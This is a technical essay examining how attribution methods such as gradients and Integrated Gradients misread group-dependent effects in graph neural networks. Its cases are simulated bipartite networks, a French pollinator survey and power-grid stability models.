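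$$\frac{\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)}{2}=\frac12$$

The best prediction from $x$ alone is a flat line, with zero slope in both groups. The sign of the slope in any trained model would therefore depend on chance in the sampling and in the random starting weights, and a split of 14 to 16 looks very much like the result of chance.

When the groups are unequal in size, the model learns a weakened version of the larger group's effect and applies it to every node. For example, if 70% of the nodes belong to the first group, the best prediction at $x=2$ is $0.7\times0.88+0.3\times0.12=0.65$. An attribution score that accurately describes the model therefore has the wrong sign for the minority.

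One objection to this argument is that the model also receives the links as input, and they carry some information about the group. Among nodes with $x=2$, one linked to 80 of the 100 column nodes is probably in the first group, and one linked to 20 is probably in the second. A sufficiently flexible network could infer the group from the links and adjust its response to $x$, but the encoder that Anakok and colleagues used can't.

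### Averaging before anything else

The decoder has the right form to reproduce the simulated links, so the restriction comes from the encoder, which computes the mean vectors of the row nodes as

$$\tilde B\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tilde B^\top X\,W^{(1)}\right)W^{(2)}$$

The product $\tilde B^\top X$ gives each column node a weighted sum of its partners' features, which behaves much like an average. The first non-linear step is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It acts only after the sum has combined the row nodes' features, when individual row nodes can no longer be distinguished.

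In these simulations, half of all possible pairs are linked on average, so a column node typically collects features from about 500 row nodes, or about 250 from each of two equal groups. The row nodes that link to it tend to have above-average values of a hidden number that raises the chance of a link, say +0.4 on average.

If the feature has multiplier 1 in both groups, the column node receives an average of +0.4. If the multiplier is −1 in the second group, 250 nodes contribute an average of +0.4 and the other 250 an average of −0.4, so the column node receives an average of zero. A noise column also averages close to zero over 500 nodes. The reversing feature is therefore practically indistinguishable from noise after the first operation, and no choice of weights in the later steps can recover it.

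None of this depends on the decoder. In 2024, Anakok used the same encoder with a decoder based on the distance between two vectors, and the cancellation would have occurred there too.

### Why a label is not enough

An obvious remedy is to add a column with the group label. The trouble is that the encoder averages the label and the feature separately, and the two averages don't determine the average of their product. For a label $g$ and a feature $x$,

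$$\overline{g\,x}=\bar g\,\bar x+\mathrm{cov}(g,x)$$

where the bars are averages over a column node's partners. The model receives $\bar g$ and $\bar x$. A group-dependent effect shows up in the covariance, which it doesn't receive.

The problem appears even in a small network with four row nodes and two column nodes, A and B. The feature raises the chance of a link in group 1 and lowers it in group 2.

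| Row node | Group | Label | Feature | What the feature does for this node | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | Raises its chance of links | A |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Raises its chance of links | A |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Lowers its chance of links | B |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | +1 | Lowers its chance of links | B |

Each row node has one link and each column node has two, so every link has weight $1/\sqrt{1\times2}=0.71$ in $\tilde B$. The column nodes receive these weighted sums:

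| Input column | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (all ones) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Feature | 0 | 0 |
| Group label | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Feature in group 1, zero elsewhere | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Feature in group 2, zero elsewhere | −0.71 | +0.71 |

A model whose inputs are a constant, the feature and a label gets only the first three rows, where A and B are identical. A and B therefore have the same hidden values whatever the weights are, and all four row nodes end up with the same mean vector, so the model cannot distinguish the two nodes with favourable values from the two with unfavourable ones. The last two rows would separate them, but the analyst has to construct the columns those rows require.

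### One slope for both groups

The same equation leads to a stronger result, which concerns Grad directly. The features of the row nodes enter the model only through $U=\tilde B^\top X$, so connectivity is some function $F$ of $U$. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to feature $j$ of row node $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{c}\tilde B_{ic}\,s_{cj},\qquad s_{cj}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_{cj}}$$

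where the sum runs over the column nodes $c$. The numbers $s_{cj}$ are the same for all row nodes. The only thing in the formula that differs between row nodes is $\tilde B_{ic}$, which depends on their links. So two row nodes with the same partners have exactly the same slope for every feature, even if they belong to different groups and have very different values. The noise that Grad adds makes no difference, because every noisy copy of the input obeys the same formula with the same links.

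In the simulations, a node's group does not affect its links, so two groups of several hundred nodes each will have nearly the same mix of partners and therefore nearly the same average slope. Adding a label column would not help either, because it would change the values of $s_{cj}$ but not the form of the sum. Even a larger change, such as adding one unit to the feature for everyone in group 1, shifts $U$ by almost the same amount as the same change in an equally large group 2. A direct test that changes one group's inputs and reruns the model should therefore show the same response in both groups.

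This matches the pattern inferred from the 14 and the 16. If the software follows the published equation, Grad probably measured the model's response in 1.B correctly, and the model had no opposite responses. Zhang and colleagues' image network, which did not use the objects at the centre of its pictures, was a similar case. The argument is weaker for real networks, where groups often have different partners and the average slopes can differ between groups for that reason.

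Grad's overall AUC of 0.267 in setting 1.B remains puzzling. The weight on a reversing feature or a noise column hardly affects the fit, because both average out to almost nothing, so training does little to shrink it. Grad counts that weight in full. This would explain why a reversing feature scores no better than noise, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.5 for its cells. But for the overall AUC to be as low as 0.267, the constant feature would have to score below noise in about 97% of comparisons. Features with constant effects did far better in setting 1.D, with an AUC of 0.853, and the analysis above does not explain the difference.

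### The links are both input and target

Training rewards the model for reproducing the links, and the encoder receives those same links through $\tilde B$, so the model can make good predictions with little use of the features.

Suppose the only input is the column of ones, and all column nodes have the same number of links and the same hidden value. The value a row node receives then grows with the square root of its number of links, as its influence did in the previous section. So the constant column alone lets the model rank row nodes by how many links they have, which is most of what the planted features determine. This fits well with the earlier experiment by Anakok, in which identifying codes predicted links as well as real features did.

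Measured effects are therefore probably too small. In the previous section's example, raising a hidden number from 0 to 1 increased the chance of a link from 0.50 to 0.73. A model that gets each node's tendency from its links can reproduce both probabilities with only a small weight on the feature. Its slope for that feature will also be small, so a faithful score will understate the planted effect. Neither balanced sign accuracy nor AUC would reveal the understatement.

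A node's own features also have surprisingly little to do with its own predictions. If all row nodes have $d$ links and all column nodes have $D$, and ReLU is ignored, the weight of a node's own feature in its own vector is

$$d\times\frac{1}{d\,D}=\frac1D$$

With 500 links per column node, that share is 0.2%, and the other 99.8% comes from the other row nodes. Two row nodes with 50 partners each share about 25 of them, so changing one node's feature affects its own vector only about twice as much as any other node's. In a survey, entering a warmer day for one session would change the predictions for hundreds of other sessions, each by about half as much. Connectivity adds up all these changes, so the total effect isn't lost, but the model has almost no way to link a session's temperature to that session specifically.

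### Designs that could hold the effect

The simplest change is to give each group its own copy of the feature, as in the last two rows of the four-node example. For group $k$, the extra column contains $x$ for nodes in the group and zero for all others. In the example with 500 partners, the two columns would average +0.2 and −0.2, where the single column averaged zero. Each column has its own weights, so the slopes can have opposite signs. The analyst would then read the effect in group $k$ from column $k$. This requires one column for every combination of group and feature, and the model has few nodes to learn from when a group is small.

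Another option is a separate weight matrix for each type of node, so that a row node in group $k$ sends $x_iW_k$ instead of $x_iW$. In the first layer, this is algebraically equivalent to using group-specific columns, because stacking the matrices $W_k$ vertically gives the weights for those columns.

A non-linear step before the averaging would also work, provided the node has a group label. Let $g$ be 1 in group 1 and 0 in group 2, and let $M$ be larger than any value of the feature. Then

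$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-M(1-g)\big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(-x-M(1-g)\big)=\begin{cases}x & \text{in group 1}\\ 0 & \text{in group 2}\end{cases}$$

so a small network applied to each node separately can construct the group-specific column by itself. Unlike the hand-made columns, it has to discover this during training, and it may not. Without a label it has no chance, because it sees the same $x$ in both groups.

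These changes let the model represent a group-dependent effect but do little to encourage it, because the model can still use the links as a shortcut. Hiding some of the links from the encoder at each training step, and scoring the model only on its predictions of the hidden ones, would weaken the shortcut, though the model could still infer a good deal about a node's hidden links from its visible ones.

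Anakok and colleagues did not test the missing label, the early averaging and the use of links as input separately, so it is unclear from their results how much each contributed. Their full list of simulations includes two settings with group labels, one with two groups and multipliers of 1 and −1, and another with four groups and all three multipliers, but the paper gives no results for either. If the analysis above is right, the labels should make little difference in these settings, and Grad should still give a reversing feature nearly the same score in every group.

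## A pollinator survey with 83 plant genera, simulated and real

The simulated networks above had a few groups, most of them with hundreds of nodes. The survey that prompted this work has 83 groups, one for each plant genus, and its data come from volunteers who chose when and where to observe. Anakok and colleagues first simulated the survey's protocol with known effects built in, then applied the methods to the real records.

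### The survey

Spipoll is short for *Suivi photographique des insectes pollinisateurs*, or photographic monitoring of pollinating insects. According to Vigie-Nature École's *SPIPOLL*, the French Office for Insects and their Environment and the Muséum National d'Histoire Naturelle created it to measure how the diversity of these insects varies across metropolitan France. Volunteers choose a flowering plant, watch it for 20 minutes, and use a fixed online list to name the insects they photograph. Professional entomologists then check the names. The list is fairly coarse because it includes only groups that people can reliably tell apart in photographs. In *Functional homogenization of flower visitor communities with urbanization* (2016), it had 285 taxa, including 107 single species and 20 whole families.

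Anakok and colleagues used sessions from 2010 to 2020 on the 83 plant genera that volunteers had observed every year. The data cover 26,267 sessions, 306 insect taxa and 203,244 recorded interactions, or about 7.7 taxa per session. An earlier conference paper by Anakok reports the same numbers of sessions and taxa but only 94,909 interactions, and neither paper explains the difference.

For each session, the model receives the plant's genus as 83 label columns, so it has the group labels that settings 1.B and 1.C lacked. It also receives the day, the year, the day's average temperature minus the 1950 to 2010 average at the same place, and the share of the area within one kilometre that each land type covers. Anakok's team kept only the 17 of the European land-cover map's 44 types that covered more than a tenth of the surroundings in at least 5% of cases, because noise had worsened the methods'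 results in their simulations.

Ecologists usually study networks of plants and insects, not of sessions and insects. The scores in the simulated survey therefore explain a slightly different output from before, namely the average predicted probability of a link between a plant and an insect taxon. The scores in the real analysis appear to explain the same output. In the earlier version of the model, Anakok drew one session at random for each plant and used its vector to represent that plant.

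Because the volunteers choose what to photograph, each genus has its own typical temperature and surroundings, which matters for the signs. For example, people photograph buddleias in gardens in summer and cherry trees in spring. In the simulations, however, the features have the same distribution in every group.

### A simulation of the protocol

The simulation starts with a table of which of the 83 plants each of 306 insects can visit. Plants and insects each fall into three classes, and the probability that a plant and an insect are compatible ranges from 0.95 for the most generalist classes to 0.06 for the most specialised. On average, a plant in the most generalist class is compatible with 71% of the insects, and one in the most specialised class with 26%.

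Each of 1,000 sessions then gets a plant at random and records each compatible insect with probability $p_i$, where

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\beta_0+\sum_{j\ \text{raising}}z_{ij}-\sum_{j\ \text{lowering}}z_{ij}$$

The features $z_{ij}$ affect how many of the possible insects a session records, but not which insects can visit the plant. The model again receives the features only after the group multipliers have changed them. Settings 2.A to 2.D copy 1.A to 1.D. Settings 2.E and 2.F are closest to the real survey. In both, every plant is its own group, the model receives the group labels, and the training penalty from setting 1.D applies to two feature columns.

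The table gives balanced sign accuracy, calculated from the published shares, and AUC.

| Setting | Groups | Noise columns | Sign, Grad | Sign, other three | AUC, Grad | AUC, GraphSVX | AUC, Grad×Input | AUC, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.A | 1 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.155 | 0.805 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| 2.B | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.39–0.51 | 0.533 | 0.537 | 0.942 | 0.938 |
| 2.C | 2 or more | 6 | 0.66 | 0.45–0.53 | 0.372 | 0.525 | 0.834 | 0.847 |
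| 2.D | 4, same effects | 1 | 0.94 | 0.48–0.49 | 0.410 | 0.747 | 0.752 | 0.760 |
| 2.E | 83 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.530 | 0.499 | 0.556 | 0.554 |
| 2.F | 83 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.451 | 0.501 | 0.511 | 0.501 |

With 83 groups, Grad's sign accuracy is about 0.70 and the other methods have no information about signs. It would be natural to blame the groups, but Grad also scores 0.70 in setting 2.A, which has none. There it gave a negative score to only 60 of the 90 features that lower connectivity, whereas in setting 1.A, with the same number of features and noise columns, it got all 90 right. So the sampling process and the noise can do this much damage on their own. They seem to do it mainly in combination, because with only one noise column, in 2.D, Grad still reached 0.94. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since 2.D also has the training penalty.)

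Grad's AUC in setting 2.A was 0.155, which means that a noise feature had a larger score than a real one in about 85 of 100 pairs. An analyst who used Grad to choose the important features would have picked mostly noise and done much worse than by choosing at random.

### One slope behind two signs

The results for setting 2.B show in more detail what happens to a feature with opposite effects in two groups. As in setting 1.B, the published shares fit networks that each have one feature with a constant lowering effect and one whose effect reverses between groups. Suppose each trained model has a single slope for the reversing feature, positive in 18 of the 30 networks and negative in 12.

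If we count as we did for setting 1.B, Grad then has 18 correct positive scores and 72 correct negative ones. Of the correct negative scores, 12 come from the reversing feature and 60 from the constant one.

IG and Grad×Input should behave differently. The sessions with the most links again dominate both methods' averages, and these sessions have high recorded values in the group where the feature raises connectivity and low values in the other. If the slope is positive, value times slope correctly averages positive in the first group and negative in the second, but a negative slope makes both signs wrong. The constant feature lowers connectivity but still gets a positive score, as in setting 1.A.

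| Correct signs in setting 2.B | Expected | Grad | Grad×Input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad, positive effects (of 30) | 18 | 18 | | |
| Grad, negative effects (of 90) | 72 | 73 | | |
| Other two, positive effects (of 30) | 18 | | 18 | 18 |
| Other two, negative effects (of 90) | 18 | | 17 | 19 |

The 18 in the first row was chosen to match, but the other five counts agree with the expected values to within one. Agreement this close would be surprising as a coincidence, but it doesn't prove the explanation, which Anakok and colleagues do not offer.

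If this explanation is right, IG can assign opposite signs to two groups even when the model responds to the feature in the same way in both. IG does detect a real difference between the groups from their numbers of links, which is why its AUC is as high as 0.938. But its scores don't show which group is which, because that depends on whether the model's slope came out positive or negative. This also explains how IG's balanced sign accuracy can be as low as 0.41. Two thirds of the negative effects belong to the constant feature, which IG almost always gives a positive score.

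### Twelve sessions per plant

Settings 2.E and 2.F divide 1,000 sessions among 83 plants, or about 12 per plant. Eight features have effects, and 2.E adds eight noise columns, so a separate regression for each plant in 2.E would have more columns than sessions.

With 12 sessions, even a good method should get some signs wrong. For a rough estimate, suppose an ecologist knows the recording rate $p_i$ of every session exactly and plots $\log(p_i/(1-p_i))$ against one feature for one plant. The true slope is 1 or −1. The other seven features add scatter with a standard deviation of $\sqrt7\approx2.6$, so the standard error of the slope is about $2.6/\sqrt{11}\approx0.8$, and the ecologist would get the sign right about 88% of the time. Grad's accuracy of 0.70 is well below what this very simple analysis of each plant could achieve in principle.

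It is also unclear why Grad scored 0.70. A method that gives each feature a single sign for all 83 plants would score about 0.55 if the multipliers 1, 0 and −1 were equally likely, because by chance one sign would be slightly more frequent than the other. Grad may have scored higher because the multipliers were unbalanced, which would also raise the single-sign method's score. Or some plant-specific information may have reached the slopes, which is possible because the plants have different insects. The paper does not give the distribution of the multipliers, so we can't separate these explanations using the published results.

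The methods lose almost all their ability to distinguish real effects from noise, with a best AUC of 0.556 in 2.E and 0.511 in 2.F. Anakok and colleagues describe them as barely better than random assignment in 2.E and useless in 2.F.

The real survey is more favourable in one respect: it has an average of 316 sessions per genus. With that many, the standard error in the ecologist's calculation would fall to about 0.15 and the sign would almost never be wrong. But the number varies by genus, because volunteers choose their plants and some genera are bound to be much rarer than others. Each real session may also contain less information. If $\beta_0$ was zero (the paper doesn't state its value), an average simulated session recorded about 74 insect taxa, roughly ten times as many as a real one. The real features are also correlated with each other and with the genus. It is hard to say whether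 the methods should do better or worse on the real data than in 2.E.

### Rankings in the real survey

Anakok and colleagues trained the model 30 times on the real data, and another 30 times with a correction for the observers' experience. In each training, they ranked the genera by absolute IG score and by absolute Grad×Input score, then took each genus's median rank. The published tables show the IG results, with signs from Grad in a separate column.

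The analysis uses 1,826 group scores, 22 for each genus. Of those 22, one is for the genus's own label, one is for temperature, and most of the rest are for land use. The analysis leaves out meaningless combinations, such as the score of the teasel label in viburnum sessions.

| Kind of score | Among all 1,826 | Top 100, uncorrected | Top 100, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the genus | 83 | 58 | 44 |
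| Temperature | 83 | 28 | 42 |
| All others, mostly land use | 1,660 | 14 | 14 |

In the uncorrected model, labels account for 58 of the top 100 scores, and the largest label score is about five times the largest temperature score. Land use accounts for most of the 1,826 scores but at most 14 of the top 100. From this, the paper suggests that a plant's identity might matter more for connectivity than the surrounding landscape.

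That may well be true, since some plants attract many more kinds of insect than others, but the ranking is weak evidence for it. IG scores grow with the distance from the baseline, and a label is 1 in every session of its own genus, while a land-use share is usually a small fraction. With a baseline of zero and the same slope for both, the label's score would be ten times that of a type of land covering 10% of the surroundings. With the average as the baseline, the label would still be almost one unit away, and the land-use share would often be closer to the average than it was to zero. The effect of the landscape is also spread over 17 columns, so adding up their scores for each genus before ranking would give a fairer comparison.

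The simulations can't settle the matter because their accuracy measures leave out the label columns, which account for most of the top 100 scores.

### Warm days and viburnums

Grad gives temperature a positive score for every genus. IG's score has the same sign as Grad's for some genera but not for others, and this is also true of some land-use features. The corrected model has examples of both matching and differing signs.

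| Feature | Genus | IG | Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | *Dipsacus* (teasel) | + | + |
| Temperature | *Verbascum* (mullein) | + | + |
| Temperature | *Convolvulus* (bindweed) | + | + |
| Temperature | *Viburnum* | − | + |
| Temperature | *Prunus* (cherry, plum) | − | + |
| Discontinuous urban fabric | *Philadelphus* (mock orange) | − | − |
| Discontinuous urban fabric | *Phyteuma* (rampion) | + | − |
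| Discontinuous urban fabric | *Caltha* (marsh marigold) | + | − |

Discontinuous urban fabric is built-up land with gardens and other open space between the buildings, as in most suburbs.

The positive Grad scores could reflect a real effect that all genera share. Most insects are more active in warm weather, so volunteers could plausibly have seen more of them on warm days at nearly every plant. Anakok and colleagues compare the result with research in which some bee species benefited from rising temperatures. This comparison goes a little too far, because the feature describes how warm a particular day was, and a preference for warm days is weak evidence of how decades of warming affect a population.

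But the scores might look the same even if the genera really differed. Because the encoder averages too early, the temperature slope for any genus is a weighted sum of the same 306 numbers, one per insect taxon, and the weights can't be negative. If all 306 numbers are positive, every genus must have a positive slope, even a genus whose visitors stay away on warm days.

The other published Grad signs fit this second reading. The score for the year is negative for every genus, and any land type listed for several genera in one model's tables has the same sign for all of them. These signs were the same in all 30 trainings, which rules out the random starting weights as their source. However, a model with a built-in restriction would also produce the same signs every time.

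Grad therefore can't show whether warmth has the same effect at all 83 genera, but the records could. A typical genus has a few hundred sessions, enough to compare the number of taxa on warm and cool days at viburnums alone, for example, without any network model. The paper doesn't report such a comparison.

Flowering season could explain the IG signs. If the model has one positive slope for temperature, the sign of a genus's IG attribution depends on whether its sessions were warmer or cooler than the baseline. Viburnums and *Prunus* species flower mostly in late winter and spring, while teasels, mulleins and bindweeds flower in summer. The temperature feature subtracts a long-term local average. If that average covers whole years, as its description suggests, spring sessions have low values and summer sessions have high ones.

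The land-use signs follow the same pattern. Mock orange is a garden shrub, so its sessions probably had more suburban land around them than average. Rampions and marsh marigolds grow mainly in meadows and wet places, where there is less of it. A single negative slope therefore gives mock orange a negative score and the other two positive ones. This requires a baseline near the average, or centred columns, because a share of land is never below zero.

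A label is always above its average in sessions of its own genus, so IG and Grad should agree on the labels. They do in all ten published label cases, but they disagree in ten of the 30 published cases for temperature, year and land use.

The negative score for viburnums could also come from the numbers of links, as in setting 2.B, if viburnum sessions on warm days really recorded fewer insects. This explanation is more favourable to IG. The average temperature of the viburnum sessions would help decide between the two explanations. If it is well below the baseline, the score can be explained without any difference in the insects' behaviour. An analyst who read only the IG scores would have concluded that warm weather keeps insects away from viburnums, but the more likely explanation is that viburnums flower early.

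### Correcting for experience

Volunteers get better at photographing and identifying insects with practice. If experienced volunteers also tend to go out on different days or to different places, a model may credit the weather or the landscape with their skill. Anakok and colleagues use the number of sessions a volunteer had contributed up to that point, $S$, as a stand-in for experience, and add a penalty to the training loss:

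$$\text{loss}=\text{usual loss}+\delta\;\mathrm{HSIC}(\mu,S)$$

Here $\mu$ contains the mean vectors of the sessions, $\delta$ sets the penalty's strength, and HSIC is the measure of statistical dependence from setting 1.D. The penalty pushes the model towards vectors that carry no information about experience, which may make its predictions less accurate.

The penalty also removes information about anything else that goes along with experience. Volunteers accumulate sessions over the years, for instance, so part of a real trend over time could disappear too. The highest median rank of any score for the year falls from 622 to about 1,086 after the correction, though it was already low. The simulations don't test this use of the penalty very closely. They apply it to columns that the model receives as features and show that these get lower scores. In the real analysis, the number of sessions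 is not among the listed features, and what matters is whether the other features' scores become more accurate.

The correction changes the rankings considerably. Temperature accounts for 42 of the top 100 places, up from 28, and the five highest-ranked genus labels are all different. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.73 over all 1,826 scores, but only 0.21 within the top 100. Of the scores, 63 are in the top 100 of both rankings.

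That last figure is low partly because correlations usually shrink when one looks only at the top of a list, where the items are all similar. If the two sets of scores followed a joint normal distribution with an overall rank correlation of 0.73, the correlation within the top 100 would be a little under 0.4. So the order at the top changes more than this effect alone would explain, but not dramatically more. The paper does not report how well two separate batches of 30 uncorrected trainings agree with each other, which would also help in interpreting the figure.

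The correction changes the results most for green urban areas, such as parks. Without it, Grad gives them a positive score, and they appear three times in the top 100, for *Aquilegia*, *Chelidonium* and *Sedum*. With it, the sign is negative and their highest median rank is 247. The paper offers an ecological explanation for each sign. The positive sign fits earlier research that found more pollinators in gardens, parks and allotments than in industrial estates. The negative sign could mean that parks, being part of a city, have fewer pollinators than other places. Both explanations are reasonable, so plausibility is not good evidence for either sign. Anakok and colleagues call the second explanation difficult to assert and point to the sign errors in their simulations.

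They are more confident about complex cultivation patterns, mosaics of small plots with different crops. These have a positive Grad score in the uncorrected model. They connect this with the idea that farmland can increase the range of plants a pollinator visits, citing *The Whereabouts of Flower Visitors* (2012), which introduced Spipoll, and a later British study.

An earlier experiment makes this finding seem less certain. In the 2024 conference paper, Anakok trained a version of the model 100 times with the correction and 100 times without it, then changed the land-use inputs and observed the predicted connectivity. To keep the inputs realistic, he grouped the sessions' surroundings into five typical landscapes and moved gradually from one to another. Without the correction, predicted connectivity was highest in a landscape of small mixed plots and broad-leaved forest, but with the correction,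 it was equally high in that landscape and a mostly arable one.

Without the correction, the model also predicted that moving from the mixed landscape to one of pasture and forest would lower connectivity from 0.4 to almost zero. This was implausible because the typical landscapes came from places where volunteers had recorded insects. The corrected model predicted a smaller fall. Unlike the rankings, this experiment measures the model's response directly, in units of connectivity. But it changed the landscape for the whole network, so it does not show the effect for individual genera such as viburnums or teasels.

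## Power grids with two types of node

In the pollinator survey, many of the top inputs in the IG ranking were plant genus labels. Group labels are even more prominent in a study of power grids with two main types of node instead of 83 genera. Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Explanations of Graph Neural Networks for Dynamic Stability Assessment*, trained a graph network to predict how well a grid survives a fault at each of its nodes, then scored the inputs with several attribution methods. The scores for the two types have opposite signs, which agree with the data. It is less clear why the signs are correct, or whether the scores provide any information about group-dependent effects.

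### Predicting survival after a fault

The data come from simulations of 1,000 artificial power grids in *Predicting the Fault-Ride-Through Probability of Inverter-Dominated Power Grids Using Machine Learning* (Nauck, Büttner and colleagues, 2026). Each grid has 70 to 80 nodes and runs entirely on renewable energy. About half the nodes are "inverters", which here means grid-forming inverters that connect wind or solar plants and help keep the grid stable. Nearly all the others are "loads", a label that also covers a simpler kind of inverter. Each grid also has a slack node, a reference point that is always stable in the simulation.

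For each node, Nauck and colleagues simulated 1,000 possible states of the grid just after a fault at that node. The target is the share of these states from which every node stays within set limits for voltage and frequency. A value of 0.2 means that at least one node leaves these limits in 80% of the simulated cases.

Each node has nine features. Three are labels for its type, and five are continuous: active power, reactive power and three sums over the properties of its lines. The ninth is a time constant in the inverter's control system, which is 0.5, 1 or 5 seconds for inverters and zero for other nodes. Inverters with the longest time constant are the most stable on average. Each line has five features.

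The model updates the numbers of the nodes, $x_i$, and those of the lines, $e_{ij}$, in parallel:

$$x_i(t+1)=x_i(t)+W^{ne}\sum_j e_{ij}(t)+W^{n}_{\beta}\,x_i(t)$$

$$e_{ij}(t+1)=e_{ij}(t)+W^{en}\big(x_i(t)-x_j(t)\big)-W^{e}_{\beta}\,e_{ij}(t)$$

The power-grid model carries each node's own values forward at every step, so its nonlinear functions can combine a node's type with its other features. The encoder in the pollinator study lost these individual values by averaging them first. The power-grid model also makes a separate prediction for each node and does not receive the answer as an input. It should therefore be able to learn a group-dependent effect if the data contain one.

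Sadric and colleagues measure performance by a skill score,

$$SS=\frac{R^2_{\text{model}}-R^2_{\text{linear}}}{1-R^2_{\text{linear}}}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance that a model explains. A linear regression on the node features reaches an $R^2$ of 0.62. The graph network reaches 0.965 and a skill score of 0.903, so it removes about 90% of the error that the regression leaves. Boosted decision trees, which see only one node at a time, barely improve on the regression.

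### Type dominates

IG and Shapley value sampling both give "is load" a strongly positive score and "is inverter" a strongly negative one. The time constant gets a moderate score, and the five continuous features get scores near zero. The boosted trees also rely most on "is inverter".

Sadric and colleagues then retrained the network on different subsets of the inputs, with these results among others:

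| Inputs | Best $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| All node and line features | 0.967 |
| All node features, no line features | 0.925 |
| Type labels and line features | 0.901 |
| Everything except the time constant | 0.898 |
| Time constant only | 0.839 |
| "Is inverter" only | 0.806 |
| Three continuous node features and line features | 0.023 |
| Three continuous node features only | 0.024 |

The paper summarises this as 0.90 for type alone and about 0.02 for continuous features alone. The first figure includes the line features, and the second covers only three of the five continuous node features. Even so, the network reaches 0.806 with a single yes-or-no label, well above the 0.63 that the trees achieve with all nine features. It also receives the labels of the surrounding nodes, which apparently helps a great deal.

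The ablation supports the claim that continuous features matter little by themselves better than the scores do. *Predicting Fault-Ride-Through Probability of Inverter-Dominated Power Grids using Machine Learning* (Nauck, Büttner and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the dataset paper, gives the distribution of active power, which is symmetric around zero because producers and consumers are equally common. IG scores for such a feature tend to cancel in a signed average, as they did in the simulated networks, even if the model relies heavily on the feature. Sadric and colleagues don't explain how they pool the scores over nodes, so cancellation could explain part of the low score. Ezeakunne, Tabarez and colleagues (2026), in *PowerModelsGAT-AI*, avoid this problem in a different power-grid model by averaging absolute IG scores, but those averages don't show the direction of an effect.

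### Why the label keeps its sign

A type label is either 0 or 1, so, like a land-use share in the pollinator survey, it is never below a baseline of zero. Averaging therefore can't cancel its direction, which explains the labels' signs.

However, according to the appendix, Sadric and colleagues standardised all features before training the network. Standardising a feature means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. With two equally common types, a label of 0 or 1 becomes roughly −1 or +1, and a baseline of zero represents the average node.

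Suppose a linear model predicts 0.9 for loads and 0.2 for inverters and relies equally on the two labels. If we ignore the slack node, the IG scores are as follows.

| Coding of the labels | Node | "Is load" | "Is inverter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Load | +0.35 | 0 |
| 0 or 1 | Inverter | 0 | −0.35 |
| 0 or 1 | Average | +0.175 | −0.175 |
| −1 or +1 | Load | +0.175 | +0.175 |
| −1 or +1 | Inverter | −0.175 | −0.175 |
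| −1 or +1 | Average | 0 | 0 |

With standardised labels, a load receives positive attributions both for being a load and for not being an inverter. An inverter receives negative attributions of the same sizes, and the averages are zero. The published pattern is much closer to the upper half of the table. Perhaps the code did not standardise the labels, or the trained network is nonlinear in a way that happens to produce these signs.

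Curvature in the model would be a poor reason to trust the attribution scores. Let $L$ and $I$ be the standardised labels for "is load" and "is inverter". Adding the term $c(L^2-I^2)$ to the model changes no predictions, because both squares are 1 at every load and inverter. But it raises the average score for "is load" by $c$ and lowers the one for "is inverter" by $c$, and $c$ can be positive or negative. The ambiguity arises because the baseline describes a node that is half load and half inverter, and the training data contain no such node.

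The direction of the effect is clear from the simulations, where faults at loads are mostly harmless and faults at inverters are much more dangerous. The plain gradient, which doesn't depend on the baseline, gives the same signs as IG. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, reverses both signs. Sadric and colleagues call this reversal a known artefact of the method, which is convincing here because the data show which signs are right. If the effect were unknown, an analyst would find it harder to choose between the two answers.

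The agreement between IG and Shapley sampling is weaker support than the paper suggests. For a linear model with the same baseline, the two methods give identical scores, so they would share any error that the baseline introduces.

*Toward Explainable GNN-Based Dynamic Stability Assessment via Joint Feature Attribution* (Sadric and Schäfer, 2026), a follow-up on predicting the effect of line outages, replaces the baseline of zeros with the grid's actual state before the outage. This new baseline is a grid that can exist, but it also changes what the attributions measure. A node has the same type before and after an outage, so a type label would score exactly zero.

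### A difference between groups

The study establishes that loads and inverters differ. A group-dependent effect is something else, and a formula with a label $g$ (1 for inverters, 0 for loads) and another feature $x$ separates the two:

$$y=a+b\,g+c\,x+d\,g\,x$$

The difference between the groups at $x=0$ is $b$. The effect of $x$ is $c$ among loads and $c+d$ among inverters, so it depends on the group only if $d$ is not zero.

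Suppose that in one model every load has a stability of 0.9 and every inverter 0.2, whatever their active power. In another, each extra unit of power adds 0.05 to a load's stability and subtracts 0.05 from an inverter's. If power is symmetric around zero in both groups, the two models have the same average IG score for power and the same average IG score for the labels, so an engineer can't tell from a chart of pooled scores which model is the true one.

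The ablation doesn't rule out group-dependent effects either. Continuous features alone give an $R^2$ of 0.02, which one would also expect if their effects were strong but opposite in the two groups, for the same reason as in the simulations without group labels. The informative comparison is between models that can distinguish the two types. The time constant is enough to separate inverters from loads, and a model that uses it without any other node or line features reaches an $R^2$ of 0.839. Adding the other eight node features raises this to 0.925. Effects that depend on type might explain some of that gain, but so might the slack label or effects that are the same for both types.

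The time constant comes closest to a group-dependent effect in this study, and its score shows how a difference between groups can hide an effect within one group. A longer time constant makes an inverter more stable, yet most of the methods give it a negative score. Suppose a model that uses only this feature predicts 0.90 for loads, whose time constant is zero, and 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 for inverters with time constants of 0.5, 1 and 5 seconds. With a baseline of zero, the IG scores of the three inverters are −0.80, −0.75 and −0.65. All three are negative because only inverters have values above zero, and the model predicts less for them than for loads. The benefit of a longer time constant is visible only when the inverters are compared with each other.

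This may not be the whole explanation. In the 2024 preprint, Nauck and colleagues coded the same property as −2, −1 and −0.2, or −1 divided by the time constant. With that coding, stability rises with the feature up to zero, the value for loads, and a negative score means that the value is below the baseline. Sadric and colleagues list the time constant itself as the input, so the first explanation seems more likely, but the code needs to be checked before the sign is called an error.

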